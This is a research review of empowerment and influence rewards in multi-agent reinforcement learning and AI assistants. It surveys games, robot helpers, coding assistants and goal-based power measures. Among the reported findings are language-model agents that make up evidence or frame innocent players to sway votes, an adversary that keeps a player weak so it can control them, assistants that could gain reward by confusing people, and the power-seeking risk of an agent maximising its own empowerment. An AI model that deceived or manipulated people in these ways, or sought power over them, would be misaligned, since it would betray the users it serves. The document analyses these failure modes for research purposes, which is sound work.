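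With language models, the influence usually passes through messages. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models to play a version of *Among Us*, in which crewmates try to identify a hidden imposter. After each message, the researchers measured how likely the other crewmates were to vote for the true imposter, and rewarded the speaker for any increase. They also trained each crewmate to predict the imposter from the discussion. These models won twice as often as models trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of the improvement came from the prediction training, and the speaking reward added relatively little.

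Other methods reward influence based on its results. *PIMAEX* (2025) includes a term that multiplies an agent's influence on a partner by the partner's reward, so an agent can lose reward by influencing a partner who then does badly. *MAPoRL* (2025) trains language models to solve problems together and rewards each response according to a verifier's scores for the answers it influenced. Both methods require a measure of good results, which pure empowerment was meant to avoid.

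### When the team gains and a member loses

Joint empowerment has no term for how options are divided among the members. Suppose two robots, A and B, work in separate bays and each can reach four positions, so together they can produce 16 arrangements. If A takes B's battery, A can reach 32 positions but B can't move at all. The table gives the scores in bits.

| | A's empowerment | B's empowerment | Joint empowerment |
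|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its battery | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A takes B's battery | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The exchange raises the team score by 1 bit, so A should take the battery. B uses the same score, so B should hand it over. The score rises whenever the exchange lets A reach more than 16 positions.

A member can also lose all of its own empowerment without changing the team's score. If someone disconnects B's switch on the staircase lamp, A can still decide whether the lamp changes, and joint empowerment remains 1 bit. B's own empowerment, which was 1 bit if A left its switch alone, falls to zero. The score protects a member less the more easily others can do what that member does.

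This may be acceptable if one company owns both robots, but not if B is a person or works for someone else. Van der Heiden and colleagues would not have seen this problem in their experiments, because they reported results for the team and because the ordinary reward in the landmark task already required all three agents to get somewhere useful.

A similar issue arises in *Learning to Choose* (Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues, 2026), where a team of language-model agents works as a chain of command to carry out statistical analyses. Some agents choose a method, and others write the code, check it and evaluate the results. The paper defines "system empowerment" as I(A;O|s), where A is the chosen method and O is the result. This quantity involves no maximisation, so it is a form of effective empowerment.

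If an agent misunderstands the chosen method and writes code for a different one, the choice is harder to infer from the result and the score falls. To prevent this, the system checks at several points that the work still matches the original decision. That makes sense when departures are mistakes, but the score would also fall if a coding agent always replaced a bad method with a good one, because two different choices would then lead to the same result. The measure treats the later agents' independent judgement as noise, even when it improves the analysis.

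### Influence that the partner may not want

Suppose one robot knows which of two doors leads outside and signals the right one to a second robot, which follows the advice. Another robot can stand in a doorway and force its neighbour to take a longer route. The signalling robot and the blocking robot can each determine which way their partner goes, so each has 1 bit of transfer empowerment, even though one helps its partner and the other obstructs it. Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment doesn't measure whether a reaction is good, and rely on the task reward to select useful ones.

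*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* makes the same point about social influence, which earns a reward whether or not it benefits either agent. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent's actions could influence another agent uncooperatively, but argue that messages are safer because a listener that learns only from its own task reward can ignore them, and so should respond only when they help. They add that this may depend on repeated contact, which gives listeners time to learn to ignore a dishonest speaker.

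Language models weaken this argument because they already tend to respond to what others write. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), which traces how models change their positions in discussions, cites recent findings that a capable peer can override an agent's correct reasoning. *ToMAP* (2025) trains a model to persuade by rewarding it for shifting another model's agreement with a claim. A high score shows that the persuasion worked, but not that the listener is better off.

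Agents rewarded for leading others to the truth may still lie to do it. The crewmates that Sarkar and colleagues trained often made up evidence to persuade others to vote for the real imposter. Their reward depended on the listeners' final beliefs, so a convincing lie could get as much reward as an honest report. Imposters trained with the reward reversed learned to blame innocent players, and the crewmates sometimes believed them.

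In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) tried rewarding agents for being influenced as well as for influencing. In one experiment, two agents move around a circle and can detect each other when they meet. One agent knows which half of the circle its partner should be in, and it alone receives the task reward when the partner is there. With both kinds of influence reward, this agent learned to guide its partner to the correct half. Learning to do so was harder without the reward for being influenced.

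Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for signs of help in the behaviour of an agent's teammates. Their method credits an agent when its action makes its teammates more certain what to do or brings their preferences closer together. For example, when one player steps on a key that unlocks a shorter route, its teammate becomes more likely to go that way. This gives some indication of helpfulness without knowing the reward. But a robot that blocks every exit except one also makes its neighbour more certain where to go, so greater certainty can be a sign of coercion as well as help.

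## Rewarding an agent for another agent's options

An agent rewarded for influencing its partner can gain as much by obstructing it as by guiding it. If the agent is instead rewarded for its partner's empowerment, it gains only when the partner can do more. The pendulum that helped its weaker neighbour to rise followed a rule of this kind. Most proposals for such rewards concern assistants, such as robots or computer programs, that should help a person without knowing what the person wants.

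Assistants more often infer a person's goal from their behaviour and then work toward it, which can fail badly if the guess is wrong. *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. The person is heading for door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that one. A robot that raised the person's empowerment would open both B and C, and would need to know what the person can do but not which door they want. Opening the other two would add nothing, because door A is too small for the person and door D leads to the same place as C. If the person can also stay put, opening B alone gives them 1 bit of empowerment, while opening B and C gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

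The argument for this approach is that many different goals require the same things, such as money, health and freedom of movement. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) cites a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues in support. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures, and another leads to a copy of that set plus other futures. Under some conditions, the second action is the best choice for more of the possible goals. The theorem is about goals in general, so it guarantees nothing about a particular person's goal.

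### A companion for computer games

Characters in computer games usually follow hand-written rules, which can break down when the game world changes. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, proposed a more general rule for a companion that helps the player. It should keep the player alive and able to act, support the player without getting in the way, and preserve itself so that it can go on helping. For each action a that it could take, the companion calculates

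score(a) = 0.5 × E(player) + 0.3 × E(companion → player) + 0.2 × E(companion),

and it takes the action with the highest score. Each E is the empowerment expected after the action, with a lookahead of two moves. The middle term is transfer empowerment, which here measures how much the companion's actions can affect what the player senses. It keeps the companion close enough to be useful.

Because the characters move in turn, the companion predicts how any enemies will respond to its action and calculates the player's empowerment at that point. It then considers every move the player might make before calculating the other two terms.

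In one test, an enemy is about to shoot the player. A dead player has zero empowerment, so the player's term is highest if the companion confronts the enemy at close range or steps into the line of fire. The term is lower if the companion faces the player, because its weapon then also threatens the player.

Under the plain formula, a wound that won't kill the player within two moves doesn't lower the player's empowerment, because a wounded player has as many moves as a healthy one. Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this by assuming that actions fail more often as health declines. For example, an agent that can only stay or leave by one exit has 1 bit of empowerment at full health. At half health, its attempts to leave fail half the time, so its empowerment falls to 0.32 bits.

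The weights came from trial and error, and they allow the companion to sacrifice some of the player's options. An action that reduces the player's empowerment by 1 bit still raises the score if it increases the companion's own empowerment by more than 2.5 bits. The evaluation consisted of watching what the companion did in a few scenarios, so it doesn't show how often players would benefit.

### The same rule with the sign reversed

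In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) turned the companion into an adversary by giving the player's empowerment a negative weight. The standard weights were 0.5 for the adversary's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer empowerment, with a lookahead of three moves.

With these weights and a long-range weapon, the adversary kept to its own part of the level and shot the player only when the player entered it. When it gave much less weight to its own empowerment and more to reducing the player's, it hunted the player down. In another test, it could fire at the player from a distance by stepping on triggers, and it chose the triggers for the guns that the player was about to pass.

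In one test, the player stood on a platform surrounded by lava, which took away health at every step. An adversary that could push other characters pushed the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When the experimenters also let the adversary heal others, it still pushed the player in, but then healed the player just enough to prevent death. The player's empowerment stayed low because the player was too weak to get back to the platform. The adversary's own empowerment rose because it still had someone to control. When the experimenters gave less weight to the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

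An agent can therefore keep someone alive only because that person is useful to control. The companion's rule creates the same incentive, since it also rewards the companion's own empowerment and its influence over the player. Only the larger, positive weight on the player's empowerment counteracts this incentive. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that someone could easily reverse the sign of an assistant's empowerment reward, for example to handicap political opponents.

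### A replacement for Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots must protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. These laws are hard to program because a robot would have to understand words such as "harm". Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose three quantities with a similar purpose that don't require a robot to understand human language or conventions. The human's empowerment stands in for protection, the robot's own empowerment for self-preservation, and transfer empowerment for responding to what the human does.

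Rewarding a robot for a person's empowerment also discourages overprotection. A robot that aimed only to prevent injury might lock the person in a padded room, but the person would have very little empowerment there.

Du and colleagues note that the transfer term measures the human's influence on the robot, whereas the game companion's term rewards the companion's influence over the player. A robot that ignores every command scores zero on the human-to-robot term, which is therefore closer to a measure of obedience than the companion's term is.

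However, the term doesn't require the robot to do what a command means. A robot that always turned left on hearing "right" and right on hearing "left" would score as well as an obedient one. The human's own empowerment doesn't rule this out either, because a person who knows about the reversal can still send the robot either way. Salge and Polani support their proposal with proof-of-principle scenarios, so its value for real robots and people has yet to be shown.

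### Clearing a path without knowing the destination

Du and colleagues' method doesn't reward the assistant for its own empowerment. It adds a single term to whatever reward the assistant already has:

reward = ordinary reward + c × E(human),

where c sets the importance of the human's empowerment. The ordinary reward covers things like avoiding collisions.

The first test used a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person, who heads straight for a goal that the assistant can't see. The assistant can move the blocks. It estimates empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. The table compares this assistant with ones that infer the goal. It shows the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

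| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Raises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Raises a cheap approximation of empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
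| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference was faster and just as reliable when it had a short list that included the true goal. When it failed, the assistant had usually put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither of them moved again. An assistant that raised empowerment would then have moved the block, and Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. The averages exclude failed trials, which ran for 1,000 steps, so they make unreliable goal inference look faster than it was.

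The variance of the end states in a few random simulations approximates empowerment and is fast enough to compute while a person is playing. However, it measures how widely the end states spread, whether or not the person controls them. Gusts that blow a drone left or right at random would raise the variance even if the pilot's controls did nothing.

Du and colleagues used this approximation in a study in which 20 people played the game Lunar Lander. Players fire thrusters to land a craft between two flags, which most people find very difficult. A software copilot could override the player's commands. It was rewarded for landing at the right place but couldn't see where that was, so it had to rely on the player's recent commands. Players landed successfully in 33% of attempts when the copilot also received the empowerment reward, and in 17% without it.

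The empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the craft. Players rated parts of the task as easier with it, and this difference remained significant after correction for the number of questions. They also reported more control over the craft (4.7 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after the correction. Some said that the extra stability reduced their control over left and right movement.

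The weight c had to be small. When it was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft near the ground has less room to move. Landing was the goal of the game, but it reduced the empowerment score. The study therefore shows that empowerment can improve an assistant that also has a task reward, but not that it can replace the task reward.

### Measuring another agent's choice from observation

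An assistant needs a simulator to try out sequences of actions that a person hasn't taken. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn just from watching, so they replaced empowerment with three measures of what they call choice. All three depend on how the other agent, the "leader", actually behaves:

- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader might be in after n steps.
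- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

They calculate discrete and entropic choice given the helper's actions, so the helper can't raise the score just by varying its own behaviour. When each sequence of actions has exactly one result, entropic choice equals effective empowerment. In an unpredictable world, entropic choice also includes variety that the leader doesn't control. For example, a boat adrift in a storm could end up in many places, so it has high entropic choice even if nobody can steer it.

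In the first experiment, the leader can reach an apple only if the helper stands on a switch that keeps a door open. In the second, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a narrow passage. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future held the door open in the first experiment and kept out of the passage in the second.

Short-sighted helpers failed. Some never opened the door, and others blocked the leader from entering the passage because the leader would have few choices in a dead end. Du and colleagues' method, tested at horizons from one to 12 steps, succeeded in both tasks only at two. It opened the door at two to five steps and left the passage clear at one and two. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that its estimate mixed the helper's own options with the leader's.

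For larger worlds they used immediate choice, which is the easiest to calculate. In a foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with one that moved at random. A helper trained to increase the leader's immediate choice eventually helped the leader collect about as many apples as a helper trained on the leader's own reward.

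In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield a leader from its pursuers. They did better than helpers trained on the leader's reward, perhaps because that reward arrives mainly when a pursuer catches the leader, whereas the amount of choice the leader has changes at every step. In both games, the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, so they didn't test whether a helper could learn to estimate it by watching the leader.

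Maximising other agents' choice also worked in a task with no movement. A helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of which used only two kinds. The consumers failed to get what they needed in about 34% of attempts when the helper assigned resources at random, in 7% to 8% when it maximised their choice, and in 8% when it was trained on their actual preferences.

However, immediate choice is a questionable measure of help, because uncertainty about someone's next action can mean either that they have several good options or that they don't know which option is good. A traveller who knows the way has an immediate choice of zero at every junction, while a lost traveller who picks among four roads at random has 2 bits. The method of Selmonaj and colleagues, which credits an agent for making its teammates more certain what to do, would instead rank the traveller who knows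 the way higher. A helper that maximises immediate choice could increase its reward by confusing the person.

### Learning what difference a person's actions make

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses effective empowerment, which avoids counting random results as control. It uses a contrastive method to estimate this measure from experience, training a neural network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

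1. Record many moments from the person's and assistant's activity, and pair each with a state that followed some time later.
2. Train the network to score true pairs of moments and later states above pairs mixed up at random. The network sees the current state and both agents' actions.
3. Train a second set of scores in the same way, but hide the person's action.
4. Subtract the second score from the first. Apart from a constant, the result estimates how much the person's action changed the probability of what followed, on a logarithmic scale.
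5. Use this difference as the assistant's reward.

The button and lamp from the beginning show why this works. Someone who doesn't know which button the person pressed gives each colour a probability of 0.5, while someone who knows gives the matching colour 0.9 and the other 0.1. The base-2 logarithm of the informed probability divided by the uninformed one is 0.85 bits when the lamp matches, which happens nine times in ten, and −2.32 bits when it doesn't. The average is 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between button and lamp.

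The paper also proves a link between effective empowerment and reward. Let β measure how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones. Then, for a sufficiently long horizon,

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment),

where e is about 2.718. If an assistant quadruples the person's effective empowerment, it doubles the reward that the theorem guarantees. The average covers all the goals the person might have, and the proof assumes that these are spread evenly over every state of the world. It also assumes that the person can reach every state from the start. A real person has particular goals, and for some of them the reward could fall while the guaranteed average rises.

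In the grid with blocks, this method did about as well as Du and colleagues' method when there were two blocks. With more blocks, Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The harder tests used *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

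| Assistant | Asymmetric kitchen | Ring-shaped kitchen | Cramped kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the person's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Du and colleagues' method | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Acts at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. It did this because adding to the same pot gave the person's action a larger effect. Random action did better than reward inference in the cramped kitchen and about as well elsewhere, so the method's gain over random action is a better measure of its value than its gain over weak competitors.

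### Preserving options instead of increasing them

Some assistants don't need to help anyone, only to avoid leaving people worse off. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to an agent's reward for the effect of its work on those who come after it. They don't measure this effect in bits. They use each person's value function, V(s), which is the total future reward that the person can expect from state s. The agent doesn't know anyone's value function, so it works with a list of possible ones and their probabilities, P(V). When it finishes in state s′, it receives

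α × Σ P(V) × V(s′), summed over V,

in addition to its ordinary reward (the formula also allows for discounting). They call α a "caring coefficient". An agent with α = 0 ignores everyone else.

This formula still rewards the agent for actively helping. To reward it only for doing no harm, Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with

min(V(s′), V(s₀)),

where s₀ is the state in which the agent started. The starting state serves as a baseline. The agent loses reward if someone ends up below the baseline but gains nothing by raising them above it.

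The same technique would work with empowerment. The table gives the scores, in bits, for a person who can reach eight places at the start.

| What the agent does | Places the person can then reach | Reward for increasing options | Reward for preserving options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Clears a blocked path | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Parks in a doorway | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both rewards discourage parking in the doorway, but only the first encourages the agent to clear the path. The second also gives the agent less reason to interfere in people's lives, since it can't gain by giving them options they didn't ask for.

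Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the baseline with several agents who take turns playing with a doll and enter the room at different places. An agent that maximises the others' average value leaves the doll closer to most of them. An agent that considers only the worst case puts it where the longest walk any of them must take is as short as possible. An agent that uses the baseline leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

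The choice of baseline affects what the agent is penalised for. If a storm blocks a path while the agent is working, a comparison with the starting state penalises the agent unless it clears the path. If a person is halfway through building a bridge, the same comparison lets the agent knock it down without penalty, because the bridge wasn't finished at the start. Comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing corrects both errors, but that outcome has to be predicted. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had already studied both kinds of baseline, but they measured the effect on the agent's own future abilities. Such a measure could miss the harm done when an agent takes the only key to a shared workshop, because the agent itself can still get in.

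The main experiment uses such a key. Two agents each have to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in a factory, and leave. Each step carries a penalty of 1 point. The table shows how the results vary with how much the first agent cares about the second when both work at the same time.

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
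| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so a coefficient of 1/90 is enough to make it worthwhile. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, which doesn't improve the total. When the agents worked one after the other, a first agent with a high coefficient also carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second. This took the first agent at least as much effort as it saved the second.

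*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents these ideas as a way for an AI agent to respect people with different values. Its example is a robot chef in a student kitchen, which should clean up, leave some milk and keep allergens away from other people's food. The paper also describes a version that doesn't need value functions. This version uses a list of skills, each with the set of states in which someone could start it, and rewards the agent for the share of skills that people can still start when the agent finishes.

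Suppose students are equally likely to want to do any of ten things in the kitchen, and a mess would prevent three of them. With a coefficient of 20, cleaning up raises the reward from 14 to 20, so the robot will clean up if doing so loses it less than 6 points. This version is closer to preserving options than the one with value functions, but someone who can start a skill can't necessarily finish it successfully.

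An agent with any of these rewards may have a reason never to finish, because it is penalized for the harm it has done only when it finishes. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step carries a penalty, there is no discounting and the agent is always able to finish. They leave open how the agent would obtain a realistic list of value functions or skills. People's value functions may also be on different scales, in which case the person with the largest numbers counts most.

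### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Language models that help programmers often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then does something the programmer didn't intend. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train a model to write only the predictable part and leave the next decision to the programmer. Their method, called Empower, needs only examples of finished programs:

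1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that comes next in the actual program.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, and stop before the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest the text up to that point and no more.

For example, if the next four tokens have probabilities 0.95, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.5, their product is 0.83 after three tokens and 0.42 after four. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest the first three.

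The connection with empowerment comes from an upper bound. If A is the programmer's next token and F is the program's later text, then

I(A;F) = H(A) − H(A|F) ≤ H(A),

given the text so far. A predictable token has low entropy, so the programmer has little effective empowerment when typing it. The assistant can write it for them and bring them sooner to a point where their choice matters.

The bound implies that predictable text can't carry much information about the rest of the program, but not that unpredictable text carries a lot. A programmer's name for a temporary variable, for example, may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. Empower stops there too, just as it would at an important design decision. It doesn't calculate whether a suggestion leaves the programmer with more empowerment later, so it is better described as a rule for finding decisions than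 as a direct measurement of someone's options.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 programming problems, using a language model to simulate the programmer. Empower assistants raised the share of problems solved by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on the same programs. Limiting an untrained assistant to ten tokens made its suggestions almost as acceptable as Empower's in some cases, but led to fewer correct programs. The model that simulated the programmer had generated the training programs, which may have made its code easier to predict, but Empower still solved more problems than the baselines when a different model was used.

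They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person worked on a problem with an Empower assistant and with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
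| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The results support shorter, better-timed suggestions. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the stopping rule, because the human study had no assistant trained on the same programs with a different rule. All the problems came from competitive programming, and Ellis and colleagues expect that an assistant for ordinary code may need a better estimate of what the programmer will do.

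They also warn that someone could train an assistant to maximise its own empowerment, which would make it seek power in general. They argue that their method avoids this risk because it concerns only the human's empowerment. The game companion and Salge and Polani's robot lack this protection because their objectives include the agent's own empowerment.

### Limits of helping without knowing the goal

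People sometimes choose to give up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them with fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options might try to stop them, and the paper treats this as perhaps the main risk of the approach. Its use of effective empowerment only partly solves the problem. People who have made up their minds act predictably and so have low effective empowerment, which means an assistant could increase its reward by unsettling their decision.

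Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest limiting how far a helper may go to increase another agent's choices, and having the helper look further ahead. Du and colleagues recommend inferring the person's goal whenever the assistant can do so reliably. Both suggestions keep empowerment as one consideration among several. Neither determines which options are worth having, which is a problem even when the person wants more options.

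A person's options may also depend on the helper. Someone who can reach four rooms alone, and 64 with a robot that carries them on command, has 2 bits of empowerment without the robot and 6 with it. If the robot lets the stairs fall into disrepair, the person's empowerment without the robot may drop to zero while their empowerment with it stays the same. A robot rewarded for the person's empowerment with its help gets no extra reward for repairing the stairs.

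The door example from Franzmeyer and colleagues has this weakness. Their calculation assumes that the helper will stay where it is, so when the helper stands on the switch, the door is treated as permanently open, even though it closes as soon as the helper leaves. By contrast, a block that the helper has moved out of the way stays there after the helper leaves. Designers could distinguish the two cases by calculating the person's empowerment again without the helper.

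Du and colleagues argue that empowerment favours assistants that leave people in charge. They contrast a robot that clears a hallway with one that carries a person through it. Their argument holds if the second robot decides where to go, because the person then has no influence over the result. But if it goes wherever the person says, it may provide as much empowerment as the cleared hallway. Rewarding empowerment protects a person's control over the outcome, which is different from the ability to manage alone. The two user studies provide little evidence about this ability because they measured performance while the assistant was running.

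All these methods also need a model of the person, though they don't need to know the person's goal. Du and colleagues' grid assistant assumed that the person could move into any free neighbouring cell. A robot that similarly assumed everyone could climb stairs would overestimate a wheelchair user's options and might not call the lift. Methods that learn from behaviour avoid this error, but they can mistake habit for inability. If a person has never used a side door, an assistant that learned from their behaviour has little reason to keep it clear.

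The game characters treated all of the player's available moves as equally likely. Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) found this too crude, because their adversary treated the player as just as likely to walk into lava as to stay on the platform. They suggest assuming that players try to increase their own empowerment, which would suit games where progress brings more options.

The coding assistant's model of the person is the language model's estimate of what comes next. The assistant stops early when its confidence in that estimate is too low, so the programmer has to type more. If its confidence is too high, it treats a real decision as routine and makes it for the programmer, who may accept the code without noticing the decision.

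## Why more options need not mean goals within reach

Even an assistant with a perfect model of what a person can do may give them options they have no use for, because empowerment gives the same weight to an outcome nobody wants as to one that matters a great deal.

Suppose a person is locked in a room with a panel of three switches, each controlling its own lamp. In one step, the person can either set all three switches or try to walk out. A helper has time to connect the panel or unlock the door, but not both. If the panel is connected, the person can produce eight lamp patterns, so their empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and each extra switch would add another bit. If the door is unlocked instead, they can stay or leave, which is only 1 bit. A helper that maximises the person's empowerment therefore connects the panel and leaves the door locked.

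A designer could prevent this by leaving the lamps out of the sensor, so that the panel scores 0 bits. But the designer would have to know that the lamps don't matter, and empowerment was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

Effective empowerment gives a better answer only if the person behaves the right way. If they ignore the panel and keep trying the locked door, their actions change nothing, so connecting the panel scores zero. If they get bored and set the switches at random, connecting it scores 3 bits.

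The reward guarantee in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* doesn't help here, because it assumes that goals are evenly spread. For that to be true in the locked room, people would have to care about each lamp pattern as much as about getting out.

### Scoring the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure based on goals. They start with a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the person would reach it if they tried. (The full definition also lowers C(g) for goals that take longer to reach.) The person's goal attainment power is then

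I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all the goals,

where the exponent ζ (zeta) is at least 1. Heitzig and Potham call this "individual power", and they also combine the scores of several people into one.

A person who is certain to reach whichever of k goals they choose scores log₂ k, and goals they can't reach add nothing. Suppose the person in the locked room might want to be outside or to stay inside. The table gives both scores in bits.

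| What the helper does | Goals within reach | Empowerment | Goal attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects the panel | Stay inside | 3 | 0 |
| Unlocks the door | Stay inside, be outside | 1 | 1 |

A helper that maximises goal attainment power unlocks the door, however many switches the panel has.

The exponent sets how much reliability matters. With ζ = 1, one certain goal scores 0 bits, the same as two goals that each succeed half the time. With ζ = 2, the two unreliable goals together score −1 bit, so the certain goal scores higher. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions they think any measure of power should meet. One is a preference for reliability, which requires ζ to be above 1. Another is that a person's power in two unconnected situations should add up, which leads to the logarithm.

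They favour ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes happens scores log₂ k, and the score is −log₂ k if chance picks evenly among the k outcomes whatever the person does. They chose this value for elegance, and a designer who cared more or less about reliability could choose another.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues also criticise empowerment, partly because it requires an arbitrary choice of horizon. They prefer a measure they call POWER, the average value an agent could attain across many goals.

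### From attaining goals to revealing them

Goal attainment power and empowerment are both measured in bits, but on different scales. In the button and lamp example, the lamp matches the button nine times in ten, and empowerment is 0.53 bits. If the person might want either colour, goal attainment power with ζ = 1 is log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits. This value is higher than empowerment even though the person has no irrelevant options.

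In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect the two measures through a third, goal revelation. It is the mutual information I(G;ξ) between the person's goal G and the trajectory ξ, the whole sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer can learn about the goal by watching the trajectory. If the goal is equally likely to be any of N candidates, goal revelation is at most log₂ N bits.

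Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

Empowerment here is the closed-loop version, measured over the whole trajectory.

**The floor.** Suppose that no trajectory can fulfil two goals at once. An observer can then guess the person's goal by checking which goal the trajectory fulfilled, and will be right whenever the person succeeds. Let e be the average probability of failure. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone can be if they guess wrong only a fraction e of the time. They may be unsure whether the guess is right, which is worth h(e) bits, the entropy of a coin with probability e. If it is wrong, they may be unsure which of the other N − 1 goals is the true one. Goal revelation is therefore at least

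B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1).

This formula applies while e is below (N − 1)/N, the failure rate of random guessing. Above that, the floor is zero. With ζ = 1 and no penalty for delay, e is 1 − 2^I/N, so the floor depends only on goal attainment power and the number of goals. If a person can reach each of four goals 90% of the time, the floor is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16, or 1.37 bits.

James Massey introduced directed information in 1990 for channels with feedback. It measures how much the person's actions so far reveal about the next state, given the earlier states, summed over all steps. It leaves out influence in the other direction, such as the effect of rain on someone's decision to open an umbrella. Here it is calculated from the person's actual behaviour, so it is a form of effective empowerment. A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the trajectory can't reveal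 more about the goal than the directed information from actions to states.

Empowerment is the maximum directed information that any way of choosing actions could achieve. The person's actual behaviour is one of those ways, so its directed information can't exceed their empowerment.

### Why the chain doesn't work in reverse

A high value at one point in the chain does not guarantee a high value at any point below it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a larger version of the locked room to show that empowerment can be high when goal revelation is zero. A person has three steps and might want to enter any of four rooms. The person can also flip one of seven switches at each step. A helper can make either the switches or the doors work.

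| What works | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven switches | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| The four doors | 3.70 | 2 | 100% |

With working switches, the person has eight choices at each step (seven switches, or waiting), so there are 8³ = 512 possible trajectories. With working doors, they can enter one of four rooms at any of three moments or stay where they are, so there are 13. If we score only the final state, the switches still score higher, at 6 bits to the doors' 2.32. But the switches don't help someone who wants to enter a room. The door they push doesn't open, so the trajectory is the same whichever room they wanted.

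The gap grows without limit as the helper adds switches. Empowerment prefers the switches whenever they outnumber the rooms, however long the person has.

Directed information can be high even when goal revelation is zero. If the person chooses uniformly at random among the eight switch options at each step, whatever their goal, the directed information from their actions to the trajectory is 9 bits, but none of it is about the room they wanted. The difference between directed information and goal revelation is exactly the information from choices unrelated to the goal, so it is zero for someone who always pursues a given goal in the same way.

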